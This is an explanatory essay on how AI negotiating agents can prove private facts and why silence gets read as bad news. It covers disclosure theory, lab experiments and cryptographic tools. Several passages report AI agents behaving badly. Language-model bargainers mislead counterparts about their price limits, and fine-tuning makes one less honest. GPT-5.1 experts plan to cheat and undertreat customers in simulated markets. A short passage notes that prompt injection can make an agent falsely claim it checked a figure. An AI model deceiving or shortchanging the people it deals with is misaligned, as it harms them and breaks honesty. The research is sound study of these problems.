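# Unraveling of private information when AI agents can make verifiable disclosures

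## What it means for an agent to prove something about itself

Verifiable disclosure means sharing private information in a form that the other party can check. Economists have studied it since the early 1980s, in settings from advertising to the courtroom. One of their central results is that when a party could prove a favourable fact but stays silent, others may hold the silence against it, which can eventually lead everyone to disclose. AI agents now bargain and buy on people's behalf, and they can offer kinds of proof that no human negotiator can, including a copy of their own code.

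Suppose two AI agents are bargaining over a used bicycle. The buyer has told her agent to pay no more than $100, and the agent holds a digitally signed document from her that states this limit. The seller's agent asks to see it. Must the buyer's agent show the document, and if it refuses, what has the seller's agent learned?

Each AI agent in this scene is a delegate, acting for a person called its principal. Something close to this scene, without the signed document, has already happened. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price, then bargained for them with no human stepping in. The delegates struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One delegate looking to buy a bicycle announced at the outset that it could spend up to $100. It agreed on $65 for a folding bike after the seller's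 delegate had suggested about $75, so the announcement did no visible harm. But the seller's delegate had only the word of the buyer's delegate that the limit was $100.

The limit, which economists call a reservation price, is worth hiding because it affects how the two sides divide the gain from trade. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) illustrates this with a bag of rice that the buyer could get elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they are bargaining over how to divide one dollar. A seller who learns that the buyer's limit is above $1.00 knows that a deal is possible, and one who learns the exact limit also knows the highest price the buyer would accept. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of the information that bargaining agents receive, calls the first use of this information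 value discovery and the second value capture.

### Sender, receiver and equilibrium

In game theory, the sender is the party that knows a private fact, called its type, and chooses what to say about it. The receiver hears the message and then acts. In the bicycle case, the buyer's delegate is the sender, the seller's delegate is the receiver, and the type is the buyer's limit. The receiver's prior belief is how likely it considers each type before any message arrives. In the standard model, which *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) sets out in full, both sides start from the same prior. Suppose the limit is $60, $80 or $100, and the seller's delegate considers the three equally likely.

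An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing course, given what the other side does, and beliefs follow from behaviour. The receiver works out what a message means by asking which types would send it. If buyers with a $60 limit prove it and all others stay silent, a seller's delegate that understands this pattern will take silence to mean $80 or $100, with equal probability. Its estimate of the average limit then rises from $80 to $90. If no buyer ever proved a limit, silence would leave the estimate at $80, so the receiver can interpret silence only by knowing who would have spoken. The pattern is not an equilibrium if a buyer with an $80 limit would pay less after proving it than after staying silent, because she would then prove it.

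AI agents do not always behave as this kind of analysis predicts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had each of five language models bargain against itself over cheap household goods. Theory suggests that a side that knows both reservation prices should do well against a side that knows only its own, but the uninformed side got the larger share of the gain from trade with all five models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles and only the seller knew both prices, the buyer got about 70% of the gain. The uninformed agents opened with aggressive offers based on their prior, while the informed ones made softer opening offers and then conceded. This may change, since fine-tuning a small open model for profit made it a stronger bargainer. For now, equilibrium analysis is better at showing what a receiver that reasons well should infer from silence than at predicting what a given model will do.

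### Talk that can be false, evidence that can only be incomplete

Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check. Formally, every type can send the same messages, so a buyer with a limit of $100 can say she will not go above $60 as easily as a buyer for whom that is true.

Verifiable disclosure, also called hard evidence, limits the messages a sender can choose. In Titova and Zhang's model, a message is a set of types, and the sender may choose only a set that includes the true one. If a buyer's limit could be $60, $80 or $100, there are seven possible messages. A buyer whose limit is $80 can send four of them: exactly $80, at most $80, at least $80, or any of the three. She cannot send "exactly $60" because that set excludes her true limit. The message "any of the three" amounts to silence, since every type can send it and its content rules nothing out. Evidence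 can therefore be incomplete but not false, and the receiver's beliefs must be consistent with it. After proof that the limit is at most $80, the seller's delegate must give no weight to $100, however little it trusts the other side.

This contrast matters in practice for language models. In the experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a judge model scored how truthful the informed delegates were about their own reservation prices, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full candour against their own interest. When only one side was informed, average scores ran from 1.01 to 1.26, close to the level the scale describes as misleading but technically true. One seller's delegate with a minimum of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. Fine-tuning made the small model a stronger bargainer but also less honest.

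An agent's statements can be wrong even when its principal wants to be honest. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, points to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that the agent follows as an instruction. The agent may then say it has checked a figure when it has not. Models are also unreliable at precise numerical checks, and a plain-language statement is too inexact for anyone to hold the agent to it later.

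Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) observed in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that cheap talk generally works better the more the parties' preferences agree, and that when their preferences conflict completely, neither side has a reason to talk. They saw cryptography as one way forward, because it can let the owner of information release it for a single narrow purpose and otherwise keep it private. Several tools of that kind now exist for AI agents, and they differ in what they establish.

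### How an AI agent can prove something

A signed credential is a statement with a digital signature that others can check against the signer's public key. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents that Google announced in 2025, uses these credentials. A user who will be away at the time of purchase signs constraints in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of two concert tickets for no more than $1000. The budget goes into a payment mandate, which the delegate shows to the payment companies, and the merchant receives a separate checkout mandate that covers the goods. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also requires the delegate to present only the parts of a mandate needed for the check. This design hides the budget from the merchant, though less securely when the merchant processes its own payments.

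A signature proves who signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. The receiver still has to trust the signer, whether that is a bank reporting a customer's balance or the customer making a claim about herself.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing more. Gopalakrishna built a system in which a trading delegate proves that a client's order stays under a cap without revealing the amount. The delegate first produces a commitment to the amount *v*, calculated as *C* = *vG* + *rH*, where *r* is a random number and *G* and *H* are two public elements of a mathematical group. The random number hides the amount, and the delegate cannot feasibly claim a different amount later. The verifier can subtract *C* from cap × *G* to get a commitment to cap − *v* without learning *v*. The delegate then proves that both *v*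 and cap − *v* lie between zero and a fixed upper bound. If the order is above the cap, cap − *v* is negative and the delegate cannot produce a valid proof. In the test case, an order of $7.35 million passed under a cap of $10 million. A proof of this kind took about 6 milliseconds to make and 1 millisecond to check.

The proof establishes that the statement is true of the committed value, but not where that value came from. A delegate can therefore commit to an invented amount and prove true statements about it.

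Zero knowledge hides the amount inside a proof, but it also doesn't protect a delegate that sends no proof. When the order was $12.5 million, Gopalakrishna's proving software produced no proof because the statement was false, and the system rejects any order of this kind that arrives without one. Someone who knows that a compliant delegate could have proved compliance in a few milliseconds can infer a breach from the missing proof.

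A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware meant to run a program so that outsiders can neither read nor alter it. An attestation is a signed report from that hardware stating which program is running. The report identifies the program by a kind of fingerprint, and a receiver learns little from it without knowing the code behind it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that attestation alone cannot convince a verifier that a proprietary agent's code is trustworthy in any respect unless the owner reveals the code. As a solution, it suggests having a language model audit the private code and publishing only the fingerprint.

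Attestation also does not verify the program's inputs. The protected program may reach the outside world only through a host computer that its users have no reason to trust, so it can run correctly on false data. Gopalakrishna addresses this with an encrypted connection from inside the protected hardware to the original record, and a construction that binds the attestation and the zero-knowledge proof to each other. The tests used a mock attestation authority, so they show that the protocol works as designed but do not establish whether it is secure on real hardware.

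Inspection can reveal the most about an agent. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with broad human-level abilities or better, that copy themselves and let the other side examine the copies until it understands their commitments. An inspector might even learn how a delegate would answer an offer that nobody has made yet, which no credential covers. But the inspector needs some assurance that the copy matches the system that will actually act. It also has to understand what it sees, and Clifton acknowledges that for very complex systems, the only way to learn how willing they are to fight may be to run simulations that use a lot of resources.

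Proving each step of a model's reasoning cryptographically would remove some of this doubt, but it still takes a lot of computation. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) also finds that the overhead limits the size of models that can be verified this way.

### The delegate's facts and the principal's

An agent can be asked about itself or about the person it acts for. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes shared technical systems that would, among other things, attach information to particular agents and to their users. The two kinds of information are treated separately here because the evidence for them differs so much.

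A delegate's code, goals and commitments are facts about a machine, so attestation and inspection can in principle establish them, though goals are much harder to determine than code. A proof may still cover less than it seems to. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) distinguishes evidence that a principal has given an agent authority, evidence that a particular request complies with a policy, and evidence of what the agent then did. For example, proof that a delegate is authorized to spend $100 does not show how it will bargain.

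Facts about the principal, such as a price limit, an illness or a plan to move house, originate outside the agent, which has at most a record of them. The agent can prove what the record contains and perhaps who signed it, but the receiver has to trust whoever made the record that its contents are true.

The bicycle buyer's document proves what her delegate may pay, but it is easily mistaken for proof of what she would pay. She might go to $120 if someone asked her, and AP2 allows for this because a merchant can return an error that brings the user back to approve a purchase in person. A buyer who foresees this can deliberately sign a low limit, and her delegate will then hold genuine evidence of its own narrow authority. The seller's delegate has to decide how much that limit reveals about what she would pay.

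A disclosure that is convenient for the delegate can also harm its principal. A delegate that opened its whole memory to show that it was not lying would reveal the price limit stored there. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for users, shows that reaching an agreement does not certify that the agent represented its user faithfully. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) points out that research on agents that can read one another's code dealt with failures of cooperation where everyone already knows the relevant facts, and neglected private information. This omission matters because code that others can inspect may reveal a weakness as well as a commitment.

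An agent that refuses every request for proof may still reveal its principal's private information. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) examines how a counterpart can infer private limits from the way an agent bargains, even when cryptography fully protects the underlying data. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, adding calibrated randomness to the agent's offers cut the accuracy of these inferences by 43–50%. This randomness does not help when the counterpart asks directly for proof and both sides know the agent could provide it, because the counterpart can then draw conclusions from a refusal.

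## A seller who can prove quality

Economists first worked out what can be inferred from a refusal to disclose in the case of a seller who knows how good her product is and can prove it at no cost. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both concluded that such a seller will reveal everything, even if no law requires it and she has no competitors. Grossman presented his result as a generalization of one in Hart and Grossman's *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (1980). Economists call the process unraveling, because the best sellers disclose first, which gives the next best a reason to follow.

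### How silence comes to mean the worst

Suppose a seller's delegate offers a good that is worth 100, 80, 60, 40 or 20 to any buyer. Buyers consider the five values equally likely. The seller knows the true value, and her delegate holds a certificate that states it. The delegate can either prove the exact value by showing the certificate or say nothing, a setup known as simple evidence. The seller is a monopolist, so she charges the most that buyers will accept, which is what they expect the good to be worth.

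If nobody showed a certificate, buyers would expect an average good and pay 60. A seller whose good is worth 100 or 80 would get less than its value, so she would show her certificate. Buyers would then know that a silent seller has a good worth 60, 40 or 20, and they would pay 40 for it. At that price, the seller of a good worth 60 would do better by disclosing. Only sellers of goods worth 40 or 20 would then stay silent, so the price would fall to 30, and the seller of a good worth 40 would disclose too. Only the seller of the worst good would remain, and buyers would pay her 20 whether or not she showed her certificate.

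The process cannot stop while sellers of two or more different qualities stay silent. Buyers pay all of them the average value of the group, which is always lower than the value of its best member. The best seller can therefore get a higher price by disclosing, at no cost.

Finer differences in quality do not change this. In *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides on corporate disclosure, Jiang considers a firm whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The price of a silent firm starts at 1/2, then falls to 1/4, 1/8 and so on towards zero. Jiang also gives a shorter proof. All silent firms get the same price, so the silent ones must be those below some threshold *v*\*, and a firm at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. The threshold must therefore equal the average of all the values up to it, *v*\* = E[*v* | *v* ≤ *v*\*], which is true only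 when *v*\* = 0.

The falling prices are steps in the buyers' reasoning, so nobody has to trade at 60 or 40. Grossman stressed that buyers also need no experience with the seller. They only have to work out which sellers would profit from saying nothing. This matters most for new products, which buyers know least about, and it would matter equally for two delegates that meet only once.

A lack of proof can drive good sellers out of the market. In Akerlof's 1970 model of used cars, owners of good cars cannot prove to buyers that their cars are good, so they keep them when the going price is too low. Good sellers here can show certificates, so they stay in the market.

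### Vague statements and the general proof

A seller with rich evidence can prove any true statement about her good, including a vague one such as "worth at least 40". But a vague statement doesn't conceal the good's quality from buyers, as Grossman showed with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples. If the box is labeled "at least six", it must contain exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty.

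Grossman's buyers therefore assume the worst case that each statement allows. The general proof relies on this assumption, known as skeptical beliefs. Milgrom called the resulting attitude "extreme skepticism".

Let the possible values be *v*₁ < *v*₂ < … < *v*ₙ, and let a message *m* again be any set that includes the true value. Suppose first that buyers are skeptical, so that after hearing *m* they pay min(*m*), the lowest value in the set. A seller whose good is worth *v* can only send messages that contain *v*, so she can't earn more than *v*, and she earns exactly *v* by proving it. Full disclosure is therefore an equilibrium, because no seller can do better by disclosing less and the buyers' beliefs are correct when every seller discloses fully.

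The remaining task is to rule out equilibria in which buyers do not learn the truth. Milgrom did this by comparing averages. Let *p*(*v*) be the price that a seller with a good worth *v* gets in some equilibrium. She could always have proved *v*, so *p*(*v*) ≥ *v*. Buyers whose beliefs follow from the sellers' behaviour can overestimate some goods and underestimate others, but their estimates must be right on average:

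E[*p*(*v*)] = E[*v*]

If no good sells for less than its value, and the average price equals the average value, then no good can sell for more than its value either, so every seller gets exactly what her good is worth. In the example, prices must average 60 across the five goods. If the seller of the worst good got 30, some other seller would get less than her good was worth, and that seller would show her certificate.

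Milgrom's own model has a fixed price and a salesman whose commission rises with the quantity sold, but the reasoning is the same. If the buyer ignores everything the salesman says and always buys the same amount, however, the salesman has no reason to say anything informative, and neither side gains by changing course. Milgrom ruled out this outcome by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to every possible report, including reports that nobody sends in equilibrium, because a buyer who saw precise evidence would want to use it. A software delegate may be a partial exception, since its principal could program it to disregard documents.

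Proof can come after the sale. Grossman's diamond seller states the weight of the stone in writing and promises to take it back if an objective party finds that it weighs less. For qualities that are impractical to describe or check, such as how well a car is built, Grossman showed that a warranty can play a similar role. If a working car is worth *b*₁ to the buyer and a broken one *b*₂, a promise to pay *b*₁ − *b*₂ after a breakdown leaves the buyer equally well off whether or not the car breaks down, so its quality no longer matters to him. A seller who offers less than this must expect to gain at the buyer's expense, and the buyer should refuse. Grossman was surprised that sellers do not offer warranties more often.

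When a buyer's attention is limited, disclosure is incomplete, but the buyer remains skeptical about what the seller omits. Milgrom considered a salesman with *N* separate facts about a product and a buyer who can take in only *k* of them. In the equilibrium he described, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable facts, and the buyer correctly assumes that each omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. The buyer still does not learn the omitted facts themselves. An AI delegate that can read every test report on a product would come closer to full disclosure than a shopper who reads only three.

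Unraveling depends on the buyer drawing the right inference from silence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined whether competition among senders could make this less necessary. They found that a single interested party may be enough to inform the receiver if the receiver reasons strategically and knows both which facts are relevant and what the party wants. If the receiver lacks this sophistication or knowledge, adding more senders does not generally solve the problem, though it can help when their interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose a naive buyer would pay 60 for any good without a certificate, and that a rival of the seller also holds the evidence and wants the buyer to think poorly of the good. The seller will prove the good's value if it is 100, and the rival will prove it if it is 20. The buyer learns the truth in both cases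 without drawing any inference from silence.

### What the argument needs

Unraveling follows from a short list of conditions:

- The receiver knows that the sender holds the evidence.
- Proof is free and exact.
- Every type gains from being thought better.
- The receiver draws the worst inference from silence.
- The receiver can use what it learns only to set its response, such as the price it pays.
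- Nobody has made a binding commitment to silence beforehand.

The cases that follow each relax one or more of these. Some of the conditions are stronger than they look.

Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". Real buyers rarely can, and a seller may be silent because she has nothing to show. A common standard for AI agents could help. If a platform requires every agent to carry a certain credential, counterparts know that the credential exists, and an agent that withholds it cannot plausibly claim ignorance.

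The receiver also has to know what to ask for. Grossman pointed out that a house can have so many possible defects that a buyer does not know which to ask about, and proving the absence of each would be expensive. He suggested that broad disclosure laws try to solve this problem. It does not arise in the example of the five goods, because a single number summarizes everything buyers care about.

The condition that every type gains from being thought better is easy for a seller to satisfy but much harder for some other senders. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) generalize this condition in *From Design to Disclosure*. In the classical models, every group of types that pool includes at least one that strictly prefers to reveal itself, such as the seller of the best good in the group. But if a buyer proves exactly how much she would pay and the seller can then make a final offer, she gains nothing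 because the seller will charge the full amount. Ali and colleagues show that in settings like this, the equilibria range from full disclosure to none.

The condition about use means that a buyer who reads the certificate can respond only by paying more or less for the good. If he could also copy the product, or use the information against the seller in a later dispute, a seller with an excellent good might prefer to let him underestimate it.

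The condition about commitment matters because the seller's incentives can change once she learns the quality of her good. Before then, the seller in the example expects to receive 60 on average whether or not she will later disclose, since full disclosure gives her 100, 80, 60, 40 or 20 with equal probability. She could therefore commit to silence with no expected loss. If buyers knew that the commitment was binding, they would learn nothing from her silence and the price would stay at 60. After learning that her good is worth 100, however, she would want to escape the commitment, and without one she will disclose.

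### How people read silence

Grossman concluded from his result that if disclosure costs nothing, sellers will volunteer the facts and no law is needed to make them do so. He urged extreme caution about extending this conclusion to cases where disclosure is costly. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) credits the theory with inspiring certification agencies, standardized information displays and truth-in-advertising laws, all of which aim to make voluntary disclosure credible and cheap.

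Jin and colleagues cite field studies, by Mathios, Fung and others, that found voluntary disclosure in many industries, but far from the complete disclosure that the theory predicts. Several explanations fit the field data. Disclosure may cost more than it appears to, or consumers may already know the facts from elsewhere. Some firms avoid collecting data so that nobody can demand it, and the very best may stay silent to set themselves apart from middling firms eager to prove themselves. Consumers may also fail to infer that silence is a bad sign. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found evidence of this in cinemas, where audiences underestimate how bad a film is likely to be when the studio doesn't show it to critics before release.

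Jin and colleagues designed a laboratory game to rule out every explanation except the last. A computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5, with equal probability, and showed it to the sender. The sender could either report the exact number truthfully or skip, and the receiver knew that these were the only options. The receiver then guessed the number in steps of one half. If the secret number was *s* and the guess was *a*, the receiver earned 110 − 20|*s* − *a*|^1.4 points and the sender earned 110 − 20|5 − *a*|^1.4, with 200 points worth one dollar. The receiver therefore wanted an accurate guess, while the sender wanted a high one. The five secret numbers, multiplied by 20, correspond to the five goods in the example above.

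In the main experiment, 212 students at New York University each played 45 rounds, with a new anonymous partner and a randomly assigned role every time. They did not learn the true number after a round in which the sender skipped. Jin and colleagues excluded the first five rounds, when the students were still learning the rules. They also repeated the experiment with 120 people at Harvard. In a separate version with 34 participants, both players learned the number, the guess and the payoffs after every round.

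| Secret number | Reported, New York | Reported, Harvard | Reported with full feedback, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 10.7% | 28% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 42.6% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 88.6% | 77.9% | 100% |
| 4 | over 97.7% | 92.6% | 100% |
| 5 | over 97.7% | 92.8% | 100% |

In equilibrium, senders should always report any number above 1. The New York students came close for the top three numbers, but they reported a 2 only 40.8% of the time. Much of the gap arose because receivers guessed too high when the sender skipped, averaging 2.02 when the true number averaged 1.58. In the terms of the example, buyers paid about 40 for goods worth about 32 when the seller stayed silent. A sender with a 2 therefore did almost equally well by reporting or skipping, which fits the observed reporting rate well. Most senders responded sensibly to the receivers they faced. Excluding the number 2, only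 about 5% of their choices were mistakes.

Receivers varied widely around these averages. After a skip, about 20% of guesses were 1, the equilibrium guess, while 18% were 3, the guess of someone who learns nothing from silence. Most of the variation was between individuals, and very little came from individuals changing their guesses over time. This may be partly because small errors lost few points. Guessing 2 instead of the best available guess of 1.5 lost a receiver less than 3 points out of about 98, although guessing 3 lost about 26.

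Receivers knew how senders behaved but did not use this knowledge when they saw an empty message. When Jin and colleagues asked the Harvard participants how often senders had reported each number, the answers were roughly right. Yet participants had guessed about 0.35 higher after an empty message than their own answers implied. In another test, 38 people guessed numbers that they themselves had declined to report in earlier rounds, and they still guessed 0.34 too high. Kindness towards senders does not explain the error, because guesses rose slightly when they no longer affected anyone else's earnings. This suggests that some receivers had been guessing low to punish silence.

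Cursed equilibrium, a theory Eyster and Rabin proposed in 2005, describes this kind of mistake. A cursed receiver's estimate is a mix of the correct estimate and the average over all types, as if the sender's choice carried no information. Jin and colleagues found that the theory could account for the typical guesses of most participants.

The theory also explains why unraveling stopped where it did. Suppose buyers of the five goods put weight *w* on the overall average of 60 and the rest on the correct estimate for the undisclosed goods. If the sellers of the goods worth 40 and 20 stay silent, the correct estimate is 30, so buyers pay 30 + 30*w*. When *w* is at least one third, they pay at least 40, so the seller of the good worth 40 has no reason to disclose. But the seller of the good worth 60 will disclose at any *w* below 1. Moderately naive buyers are therefore enough to block the last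 step of unraveling, but the earlier steps still happen even if buyers are very naive. The average guesses in New York correspond to a *w* of about 0.31.

This makes the experiment less damaging to the theory than its headline result suggests. Buyers still learned a lot about the better goods, and only sellers near the bottom benefited from buyers' naivety. The same pattern appeared when Jin and colleagues doubled the range to ten numbers. Senders reported a 5 about 86% of the time and a 3 only 42% of the time. When senders reported nothing, receivers guessed 3.24 on average, but the true average was 2.50. The finer scale made hiding worthwhile for more of the weak types.

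Feedback brought behaviour close to the prediction. By the last ten rounds of the version with full feedback, senders reported a 2 about 85% of the time, and receivers guessed 1 after 82% of skips. Earlier experiments with feedback, including one by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey on auctions in which buyers bid blind, had also found unraveling. Grossman's buyers can work out what silence means the first time they meet a seller, but most people seem to need to be misled a few times first. In many markets, buyers never get the feedback they would need to learn this. Jin and colleagues note that someone who eats an unhealthy salad dressing may never find out it was unhealthy.

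They therefore tried two kinds of summary that a regulator might realistically publish. Telling participants the average of the reported numbers, which describes only the senders who reported, did not help and moved some guesses further from the best response. Telling them how often senders had reported and withheld each number worked better, and reporting of the number 2 rose from 45.5% to 73.9% over the next five rounds. A platform in a market of AI agents could produce this second kind of summary fairly easily, since it may have records of which credentials each delegate held and which ones it showed.

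In another test, Jin and colleagues told 34 participants that they would now face a computer that reported a number only when this would maximize its earnings. Their typical guess when it reported nothing fell by just 0.1, which could be due to chance. People who know that a seller's agent is a calculating machine may still overestimate quality when it discloses nothing.

### Whether AI buyers would be more skeptical

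An AI delegate that buys for a person might avoid this mistake, because the required reasoning is short, the theory is decades old, and a delegate does not get bored or embarrassed. The closest evidence on whether current models reason this way in a market comes from simulations of expert services.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both sides of a market in which the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, as in car repair or medicine. Each market had four sellers, called experts, and four customers. Each customer had a large or a small problem with equal probability and did not know which. The expert could tell, and chose between a thorough treatment, which cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, and a basic one, which cost 2 and solved only the small problem. A solved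 problem was worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stayed away received 1.6. Experts posted a price for each treatment before customers chose whom to visit, if anyone.

In the unregulated version, an expert could give the basic treatment and charge for the thorough one. Under a rule that Erlei and Meub call verifiability, customers could see which treatment they had received, so experts had to charge the matching price. This ruled out overcharging, but an expert could still give the basic treatment to someone who needed the thorough one.

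Verifiability should nevertheless protect a customer who thinks about incentives, because the customer can tell from the posted prices which treatment is more profitable. If an expert charges 4 for the basic treatment and 7 for the thorough one, the profit is 2 on the first and 1 on the second, so a selfish expert will give everyone the basic treatment. The customer then has a 50% chance of a cure and an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, which is less than the 1.6 from staying away. If the prices are 5 and 9, the expert earns 3 either way and has no reason to cheat. With an honest expert, the customer then pays 7 on average and has an expected gain of 10 − 7 = 3. In theory, competition pushes experts towards equal profit margins, and the total income of the market doubles from 12 to 24.

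The GPT-5.1 customers did not reason like this. In markets that lasted a single round, experts with no stated goal posted average prices of 4 and 7, and all the customers bought. Experts instructed to maximize their own payoff posted average prices of 5 and 9, with equal margins, and no customers bought. Avoiding these experts was wise, because they often planned to cheat even though they had nothing to gain. But the customers bought from the experts who charged 4 and 7, who also planned to cheat and had a reason to. Erlei and Meub conclude that customers looked mainly at price levels and ignored what they could have inferred from the margins about the experts' intentions.

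Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers entered the market, but experts without an instruction to care about others still undertreated customers almost every time. Erlei and Meub compared these results with an earlier experiment on people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. The figures below show how much of the possible gain from trade each market achieved. The AI figures are for GPT-5.1 experts with no stated goal.

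| Market | Without verifiability | With verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| People, experts anonymous | 13% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1, experts anonymous | 47% | 9% |
| People, experts identifiable | 14% | 46% |
| GPT-5.1, experts identifiable | 78% | 50% |

Verifiability helped people but generally hurt the language models, although self-interested experts did better with it when customers could identify them. Overall, the experts' instructions mattered far more than the market's rules. Experts told to care about fairness or the combined payoff rarely undertreated anyone, whether or not the treatment was verifiable.

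These simulations do not test unraveling directly. Verifiability was a rule that applied to every expert in the market, so no expert chose whether to prove something, and customers never had to interpret silence. The customers also had to predict what an expert would do to them later, whereas a seller's certificate describes a good that already exists. But both situations require the skill of working out from someone's incentives what their behaviour reveals. GPT-5.1 customers showed little of this skill, even though the model had answered all the comprehension questions about the game correctly. Similarly, the human receivers in the experiments of Jin and colleagues could describe how senders behaved and still misread a sender's decision to skip disclosure.

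Erlei and Meub tested only one model, a version from November 2025, and newer ones may do better. A direct test would have language models play the receiver in Jin and colleagues' game and record their guesses when the sender discloses nothing. The test would have to disguise the game, because a model that recognizes a textbook example might recite the right answer without being able to work it out in an unfamiliar negotiation. It would also help to vary whether the sender is a person or an AI agent, since a model might interpret their silence differently.

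Even with current models, a principal can instruct her delegate to value any good without a certificate at the lowest price on the list. If every buyer of the five goods gave this instruction and sellers knew it, all sellers with goods worth more than 20 would disclose, and no delegate would have to infer anything. But the instruction works well only if every seller has a certificate to show. If the seller of a good worth 100 never had one, the delegate will still offer 20.

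## An adviser whose words cannot be checked

Without certificates, the sellers in the last section would all claim their goods were worth 100, and buyers would ignore them. But many advisers want roughly what their listeners want. A roofer may hope to sell a slightly larger repair than a house needs, but not a whole new roof that the owner would later complain about buying. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such an adviser can convey with words alone. The listener learns a rounded version of the truth, and a larger conflict of interest makes the rounding coarser.

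### Why the truth comes out rounded

Suppose a roofer's delegate has inspected a roof and knows what share of it, *s*, needs replacing. The owner considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The delegate sends him a cheap-talk message, and he then chooses a share *a* to replace. The owner wants *a* to equal *s*, while the delegate wants it to equal *s* + *b*, where the bias *b* is 0.05, or five percentage points of the roof. Each side's loss is the squared distance between *a* and its ideal share, so the owner loses (*a* − *s*)² and the delegate loses (*a* − *s* − *b*)².

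The delegate cannot convey the exact share. If the owner believed every figure, a delegate that found 40% of the roof damaged would say 45% and get the repair it wanted. If the owner subtracted five points to correct for this, the delegate would say 50%. Any other code for the exact share fails for the same reason. Whenever the owner can work out the exact share from the message, the delegate does better by sending the message for a share five points higher.

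Coarse messages avoid this problem because they make small exaggerations impossible. If the only meaningful messages are "small", "medium" and "large", a delegate can exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may lead to a much larger repair than even the delegate wants.

The boundaries between the categories have to be in the right places. Call them *t*₀ = 0, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t*_N = 1. An owner who learns only that the share lies between two boundaries will replace the midpoint, which is the average of the possible shares. A delegate whose share falls exactly on a boundary *t*_j must be indifferent between the message below and the message above. If it strictly preferred one of them, delegates just across the boundary would prefer it too and would send the wrong message. Its ideal repair, *t*_j + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

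*t*_j + *b* = ½ [(*t*_{j−1} + *t*_j)/2 + (*t*_j + *t*_{j+1})/2]

Rearranging gives

*t*_{j+1} − *t*_j = (*t*_j − *t*_{j−1}) + 4*b*

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it, so messages are more precise about lightly damaged roofs than about badly damaged ones. The lengths of all *N* intervals must add up to 1, so the first is [1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1)]/*N* long. This is positive only if *N*(*N* − 1) < 1/(2*b*), which limits the number of intervals.

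With a bias of 0.05, the right-hand side is 10, so three intervals are possible (3 × 2 = 6) but four are not (4 × 3 = 12). The three intervals are about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 long, with boundaries near 0.133 and 0.467. The owner replaces about 7% of the roof after "small", 30% after "medium" and 73% after "large". A delegate that found 40% of the roof damaged prefers a repair of 45%. It says "medium" because the resulting 30% repair is only 15 points too low, while "large" would overshoot by 28 points.

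If the bias is 0.25 or more, the delegate's words cannot distinguish even two intervals. They then convey nothing, although both sides still want a larger repair when the damage is worse.

Crawford and Sobel proved that under much more general assumptions, equilibrium communication always takes this interval form. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem stands. There are usually several equilibria. In the roof example, the parties could also settle on two intervals, or on one, in which case the owner ignores everything the delegate says. Crawford and Sobel showed that under some further assumptions, before the adviser learns the facts, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals.

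### What proof would change

The table gives the average losses in the roof example, including when the delegate can prove the exact share, say with a signed survey.

| What the owner learns | Owner's average loss | Delegate's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Which of two intervals | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Which of three intervals | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| The exact share, with proof | 0 | 0.0025 |

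In every row of the table, the delegate's loss is the owner's loss plus *b*², or 0.0025. The delegate prefers larger repairs, but an owner who understands the situation chooses the right repair on average, so the delegate never shifts the average upwards. The *b*² is its loss from this unmet preference. When its messages are vague, the owner's mistakes add the same amount to both losses.

Once the delegate can prove the share, unraveling leads to full disclosure here too, even though this delegate, unlike a seller, does not want the owner to believe the highest possible figure. In any group of delegates who stay silent, one whose share is above the group's average would get a smaller repair than the roof needs, so it does better by proving the share.

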